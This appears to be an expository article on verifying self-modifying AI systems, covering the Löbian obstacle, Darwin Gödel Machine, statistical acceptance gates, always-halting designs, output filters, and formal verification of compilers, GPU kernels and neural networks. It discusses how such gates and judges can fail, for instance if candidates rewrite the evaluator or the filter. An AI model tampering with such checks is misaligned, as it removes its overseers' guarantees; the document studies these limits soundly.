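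The time needed to find proofs is a more serious obstacle. The initial searcher runs all proof-generating programs side by side and gives each a share of the time according to its probability. If each instruction is one of two equally likely choices, a program of 100 instructions has probability 1/2¹⁰⁰, so the search can take about 10³⁰ times as long to find the program's proof as the program would take to run alone. Because that factor does not grow with the size of the problem, the search still counts as having the best possible order of growth.

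### Trusting a successor's proofs

Proof-based self-modification raises a separate problem when the successor also relies on proofs. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and is considering building a successor that uses the same rule and axioms. The AI would try to argue that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will do only what it proves safe, and whatever it proves is true.

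The AI cannot prove the middle step. By Löb's theorem, if a proof system that includes basic arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, and the successor uses the same system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, now known as the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. A successor with weaker axioms avoids the problem, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

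The Löbian obstacle arises with one chosen successor, even if that successor is an exact copy of the AI. The AI can easily prove that it and the copy are equivalent, but it lacks a proof that the behavior they share is safe. The obstacle is therefore not an instance of Rice's theorem, which concerns a single algorithm for all programs.

Sometimes the AI can prove a successor safe from its code alone, without relying on anything the successor later proves. For example, the last line of the code might cap every output. Proving safety is harder if the successor will design further successors in ways its maker cannot foresee, because the maker then needs a general reason to trust their reasoning. The Gödel machine can face the same problem when the value of a rewrite depends on what the new version will later prove. A fixed gate outside the AI makes the task easier because each version needs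 a proof only about its behaviour until the next change, and the designers, rather than the AI, have to trust the proof system.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Armstrong did not show that such agents keep their properties from one generation to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

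### Evidence instead of proof

People often adopt useful changes without proof by trying them out, although Schmidhuber argued that humans, like machines, cannot do much if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a self-modifying system they built that also tries changes out. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI are beneficial. For instance, a new search tool may help one language model and confuse another.

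The system starts with one coding agent, made of ordinary code around a language model whose weights never change. In each round, the system picks an agent, which reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent then takes a coding benchmark. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive of possible parents, even if its score has dropped, because a weak agent may have stronger descendants. The archive rule is therefore not meant to guarantee that every agent it admits is an improvement.

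Over 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks in Python, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several languages. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself. The results show that a system can find many useful changes without proving anything, but not that the agents preserved any property the benchmarks did not measure.

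The agents could not alter the archive rule or the way the system chose parents. Some other systems relax this restriction. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which changes how the search chooses among agents, using a measure of how promising an agent's whole line of descendants is.

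Benchmark scores are noisy, so a system that tests enough changes will eventually adopt a useless one by luck. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit this risk with an error budget for the system's whole lifetime. With a budget of 5%, the check might allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a change on the first test, 0.83% on the second, and 5%/(k(k + 1)) on test number k. These chances add up to at most 5%, so the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%.

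The guarantee covers only the stated objective. It holds only if each test is valid for a candidate chosen using all earlier results, and if candidates cannot rewrite the evaluator, its data or the record of the budget.

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, in which a program adjusted its method of numerical integration. A rule that adopted any change after a good result on eight samples accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of the runs. The gate with the error budget accepted no such changes in any run, but used about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test for each change, with no lifetime budget, also accepted no such changes and used slightly fewer evaluations than the gate.

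In a trial with an image classifier, the gate accepted one change, and accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. It rejected the next candidate, which had scored 0.4 points higher in development but got four fewer of the 25,000 test cases right than its parent. The trial shows that the procedure can run on a real learning system, but two decisions are too few to measure an error rate. In a later revision, Wu and colleagues stopped counting several of their earlier results as certified improvements.

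A system that keeps enlarging the set of patterns it can fit may eventually fit its data without learning anything general. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove that standard guarantees of learning still hold under self-modification exactly when the set of predictors the system can reach has bounded capacity. Capacity measures the variety of patterns that the set can fit. Their check therefore accepts a change only if it clearly improves performance on fresh data and keeps capacity below a limit that depends on the amount of training data. The theorem assumes that all data come independently from one unchanging source.

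A strict error budget also makes it harder to accept good changes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, analysed gates that judge a change by measured features, where safe and unsafe changes overlap. If such a gate accepts unsafe changes with probability δ, it accepts safe ones with probability at most C·δ^β, where C and β are constants and β is below 1. If δ shrinks fast enough, for example as 1/n² at step n, the expected number of safe changes accepted over an unlimited future is finite. This result does not hold for some slower schedules.

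Scrivens calculates an exact limit for a fixed number of steps. Suppose the feature follows a bell curve for both safe and unsafe changes, with averages one standard deviation apart. A gate strict enough to accept, on average, one in a million unsafe changes would accept only about 87 in a million safe ones. A verifier that could prove half of the safe changes safe would accept 500,000 of that million.

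The verifier in Scrivens's construction starts from parameter settings already known to be safe by some margin. If a bound L limits how fast behaviour can change as the parameters change, every setting within margin/L of a known safe one is also safe, and the verifier accepts exactly those settings. In a test on the language model GPT-2, where "safe" meant only that the model's prediction error stayed below a threshold, all 50 sampled settings inside the region passed. However, Scrivens estimated L from samples, so the test does not prove the region safe.

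The theorem depends mainly on the overlap assumption, though Scrivens presents the result as a divide between classification and verification. The assumption is that no combination of features picks out a region containing only safe changes. Without it, a classifier could use distance from a known safe setting as a feature and accept the same region as the verifier without error.

The figure of 500,000 also includes safe changes that improve nothing, and it assumes that the verifier's success rate never drops. If the bound L is derived from the network's equations instead of from samples, the region around GPT-2 has room for only about three and a half training steps. To go further, someone would have to prove another starting point safe.

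## Program classes and proofs that make verification possible

Rice's theorem applies to the class of all programs in a general-purpose language. A designer can avoid it by allowing an AI to rewrite itself only as a program from a smaller class. If an algorithm decides equivalence within that class, a gate can accept every equivalent replacement and reject all others.

### Classes with an algorithm for equivalence

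Finite automata are the simplest such class. A deterministic finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time, is always in one of a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects depending on the state it ends in. An algorithm can compare two automata by tracking which pair of states they are in as they read the same input. Automata with 10 and 20 states have at most 200 pairs, so the algorithm can find every pair that some input leads to. The two are equivalent if and only if none of these pairs combines an accepting state with a rejecting one.

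A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack, an unlimited memory that it can read only from the top. The stack lets it check, for example, whether nested brackets match. Géraud Sénizergues won the Gödel Prize for proving that equivalence is decidable for deterministic pushdown automata. Equivalence is undecidable for nondeterministic ones, which may choose between several moves, even though an algorithm can tell whether any given one accepts any given input.

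Loop programs show a similar boundary. Meyer and Ritchie (1967), in *The complexity of loop programs*, studied a language that can only set a register to zero, copy a register, add 1, and repeat a block of instructions. This program doubles X:

```
LOOP X
  X = X + 1
END
```

The value of X when the loop starts fixes how many times it repeats, so every loop program halts. Loop programs cannot compute every computable function, but they can compute powers, prime numbers and the other arithmetic functions people normally use.

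Tsichritzis (1970), in *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs*, gave an algorithm that decides equivalence for loop programs without nested loops, and proved that no such algorithm exists once loops may be nested two deep. Hunt, Constable and Sahni (1980), in *On the Computational Complexity of Program Scheme Equivalence*, classed the problem without nested loops as NP-complete, so no known algorithm quickly decides equivalence for every pair of such programs.

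A technique that Meyer and Ritchie used to flatten nested loops shows why two levels are enough for undecidability. Take a machine M that works by adding 1 to registers, subtracting 1, and jumping between instructions. A loop program can carry out one step of M using only unnested loops. Now put that code inside another loop:

```
LOOP N
  carry out one step of M
END
```

A program with two levels of nested loops can simulate n steps of a Turing machine M, and so test whether M halts on an input w within n steps. No algorithm can decide, for every M and w, whether such a test is equivalent to the constant-0 program.

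Some pairs of programs outside the decidable class are still easy to prove equivalent. A loop program that adds the numbers from 1 to n needs two levels of loops, and so does one that multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. So Tsichritzis's algorithm does not cover them, but a short induction proves them equivalent.

### AIs that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building AIs from verified parts that always halt (*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, 2024; *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, 2025). The designer starts with a finite set of models and operations that provably have the required property, and combines them only in ways that preserve it.

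If two programs always halt, running one after the other also always halts. Other properties can be lost when programs are combined this way. For example, a program that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 always gives an output different from its input, but running it twice returns the original input.

Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteeing that a system halts makes its other properties, including alignment, decidable. The loop programs are a counterexample if inputs can be arbitrarily long, because they all halt but their equivalence is undecidable when loops are nested two deep.

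The claim holds for inputs of a fixed length. A system with L-bit inputs has 2^L possible inputs, so an algorithm can run it on each one and test the output. But for 64-bit inputs, a computer that made a billion checks a second would take about 585 years. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that such checks can be intractable and suggest a tractable limit of about 2^80 checks, which would take the same computer 38 million years.

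They also point out that an agent may call an always-halting model in a loop that never ends. One of their remedies is a counter that guarantees halting by forcing the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. Another is a utility function with a penalty that grows over time until it exceeds any possible reward. This makes stopping the better choice, but the agent is guaranteed to stop only if it maximises that function, which would also have to be proved.

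Gumbau Mezquita objects that finiteness helps only with one fixed system at a time. A self-modifying AI might move to a configuration with more memory or longer inputs, and no algorithm can decide, for every property, whether it holds in all finite configurations. The objection uses a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any machine M, we can write a logical sentence describing a complete, halting run of M as a finite grid of times and tape cells. The sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts. An algorithm that could decide whether a sentence is false in every finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem.

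Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns arbitrary sentences, but a single design can still have one proof that covers every size. For example, a circuit can add two k-bit numbers using a row of k identical cells. Each cell takes two digits a and b and a carry c, and outputs a digit s and a new carry c′ such that a + b + c = s + 2c′. By induction on k, the circuit adds correctly at every width. An exhaustive check would have to be repeated for each k.

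### Filtering the output

Melo and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative to exhaustive checking, which is to test each output while the system runs. Let J be a judge, a program that always halts and either approves or rejects an output r for an input n. Suppose also that for each n we can compute a default output that J approves. Any program M can then go inside this one:

```
F(n):  run M on n and call its output r
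       if J approves r for n, output r
       otherwise output the default for n
```

F never gives an output that J rejects. The proof uses only the last two lines, so it holds however complicated M is. Melo and colleagues apply the filter only to models that always halt, but the guarantee also holds if M runs forever, because F then outputs nothing.

If every output of M passes J, then the filter F never uses the default and is equivalent to M. So, if safety means that every output passes J, each safe program has an equivalent that is provably safe. A gate that requires proofs therefore rejects some safe programs but does not exclude any safe behaviour. Constructing F does not show whether M itself is safe. F is equivalent to M exactly when M is safe, and no algorithm can decide that in general.

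Under this scheme, a self-modifying AI could replace M freely, and a gate would only have to check that the text of J, the defaults and the last two lines had not changed. This works only if M cannot alter the filter while running or affect anything except through its output. The filter also adds running time, and an AI that often falls back on the default may be of little use.

Requiring a proof that a program always halts excludes some computable functions altogether. For any sound proof system, an algorithm can list all programs that provably halt on every input. A diagonal construction then gives a program that always halts but computes a different function from every program on the list.

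The excluded functions all take too long to compute to be useful in practice. Suppose some program for a function always finishes within 2^(2ⁿ) steps. Adding a timer that stops it after that many steps gives an equivalent program that provably halts. This works for any time limit that a loop program can compute. Meyer and Ritchie noted that some of these limits are so large that a program needing that long would outlast the Milky Way on any input above 2.

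### Proofs about software in use

Compilers automatically rewrite source code as machine code, which should do what the source prescribes. One way to verify this is translation validation, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues introduced in 1998. After each compiler run, a separate tool tries to prove that the output matches the source. If it fails, the developer can reject the output. The check is sound but incomplete, because the tool may fail to find a proof even when the output is correct.

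The alternative is to verify the compiler once for every program it can compile. Xavier Leroy did this with CompCert, a compiler for the language C. The proof took roughly 40,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq and three person-years. It covers the translation from C to assembly code and relies on the formal definitions of both languages, Coq, and the tools that turn assembly into an executable file. CompCert also uses translation validation internally. An unverified procedure decides which values to keep in the processor's registers, and a verified checker tests each result.

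In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported testing compilers with randomly generated programs. They found errors in every compiler they tested, but the errors in CompCert were only in parts that its correctness proof did not cover.

The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 9,000 lines, took more work. The developers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof and spent about 20 person-years, including work on their tools. The original proof showed that the C code met its specification, but assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly were correct. In 2013, a team used translation validation to extend the proof to the machine code, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. Re-verifying one change that affected less than 5% of the code took about a person-year, because the change interacted with so much of the kernel.

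Milawa, a theorem prover by Jared Davis, can replace part of itself. It starts with a small checker that accepts only proofs written out in the most basic steps. A user can write a new checker that accepts shorter proofs, then use the current one to prove that every formula the new checker accepts also has a basic proof. Milawa then switches to the new checker. Davis built a chain of these checkers, up to an eleventh level.

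Each switch changes which proofs Milawa accepts, but every formula it accepts is still provable in the original logic. The Löbian obstacle does not prevent this, because Milawa never has to prove that its logic is true. Its users have to trust the logic instead. Magnus Myreen and Davis later used a different theorem prover to prove that Milawa is sound down to the machine code that runs it.

AI agents now write GPU kernels, small programs that run a neural network's operations on graphics processors. A fast kernel should compute the same function as a slower reference version. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, a tool that decides whether two kernels are equivalent for a restricted class in which the number of threads, data sizes, memory addresses and the outcome of every branch are known in advance.

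Volta runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers, which gives a formula for every output. It follows only one order of execution, because Driscoll and colleagues proved that every other order gives the same formulas unless threads interfere with or block one another. Volta detects both cases. An algorithm then decides whether the two kernels' formulas are equal. For example, one kernel might compute e^x divided by a sum of such terms, while a faster one first subtracts the largest input from every exponent. The subtraction multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the formulas are equal. Volta took less than three minutes on each benchmark.

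*LARK* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) handles more varied kernels by having language models write proofs that Lean checks. With GLM 5.3, the system verified 10 of 12 basic kernels, and with Opus 5.5 it verified all five that combined several operations. It also verified nine of ten kernels from widely used software and found a bug in the tenth that let threads interfere with one another. Such a bug can be a single missing line among 300 and still pass every test. Users have to trust LARK's model of the processor and its formal version of the reference program, but not the language models, because Lean rejects wrong proofs.

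Both tools treat numbers as exact, but real processors round them. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) reports AI-written kernels that were wrong even though they passed ordinary tests and verification with exact numbers. Its own method accounts for rounding.

Developers can also build such checks into the software that runs an agent. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Lean type-checks the extensions that agents write, and a change that breaks a proved property does not build.

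### Checking a change to a neural network

Training usually changes millions or billions of a network's weights at once. Equivalence is decidable for networks made of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we fix which units are on in two such networks, each network is a linear function, so a standard method can search for an input on which they differ. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on–off patterns, far too many to check one by one.

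Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, lists this problem as co-NP-complete, so a difference is easy to confirm once someone has found it, but no known algorithm is fast in every case. One of Wurm's constructions turns a logical formula with m clauses into a network whose largest output is m if some assignment satisfies the formula, and at most m − 1 otherwise. Subtracting m − 1 and applying one more ReLU gives a network that outputs 0 everywhere exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A fast equivalence checker could therefore quickly decide whether any formula can be satisfied, which computer scientists doubt is possible.

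A system that keeps training needs a guarantee that covers many possible weights, which can be even harder to prove. Weights multiply the values that pass through the network, so the question involves polynomials instead of linear functions. Wurm proves that checking whether some weights within given ranges lead to an unsafe result can be as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution, a problem that is still decidable.

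Transformers, the networks behind language models, can read inputs of varying length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that equivalence is decidable for simplified transformers in which each attention step selects a single position, but the worst cases need exponential memory. It also cites a proof that verification is undecidable for more realistic transformers if their numerical precision can grow without limit. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, points out that deployed language models have fixed precision and a fixed maximum input length, so the obstacle to verifying them is the amount of computation required, not undecidability. An agent that calls such a model repeatedly and stores results in files has no such fixed limit.

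These are worst-case results, but practical tools are limited too. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge to verify. The properties verified in such work are also modest, for example that a small change to an image does not change its label.

### Specifying goals and modelling the world

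Most of the successful proofs start from a ready-made specification. Compiled code has to match its source, a fast kernel has to match its reference, and Milawa's new checkers have to respect the original logic. For seL4, someone had to write the specification by describing what each kernel operation does. When an AI improves itself, someone likewise first has to write down which behaviour must stay the same, but nobody has an equally exact description of "harmless" or "acts in the user's interest".

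Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty of their filter is defining the judge. Developers can train a classifier to act as the judge, and some already filter language model outputs this way. The proof about the filter still holds, but it shows only that the classifier approved each output. If the classifier mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one, the system gives that answer.

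Many goals also concern what happens after the program produces its output. Whether the command "open valve 3" floods a building depends on the pipes, so a judge needs a model of the building, and a proof about the command is only as good as that model. Even models of computers leave things out. The proofs that seL4 keeps one program's data secret from another do not cover information that leaks through timing. Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks published in 2018, recover secret data from processors by measuring how long memory accesses take. LARK's developers could at least test their model of a graphics processor against the real hardware, but nobody has a comparably accurate model of an economy or of how people will react to advice.
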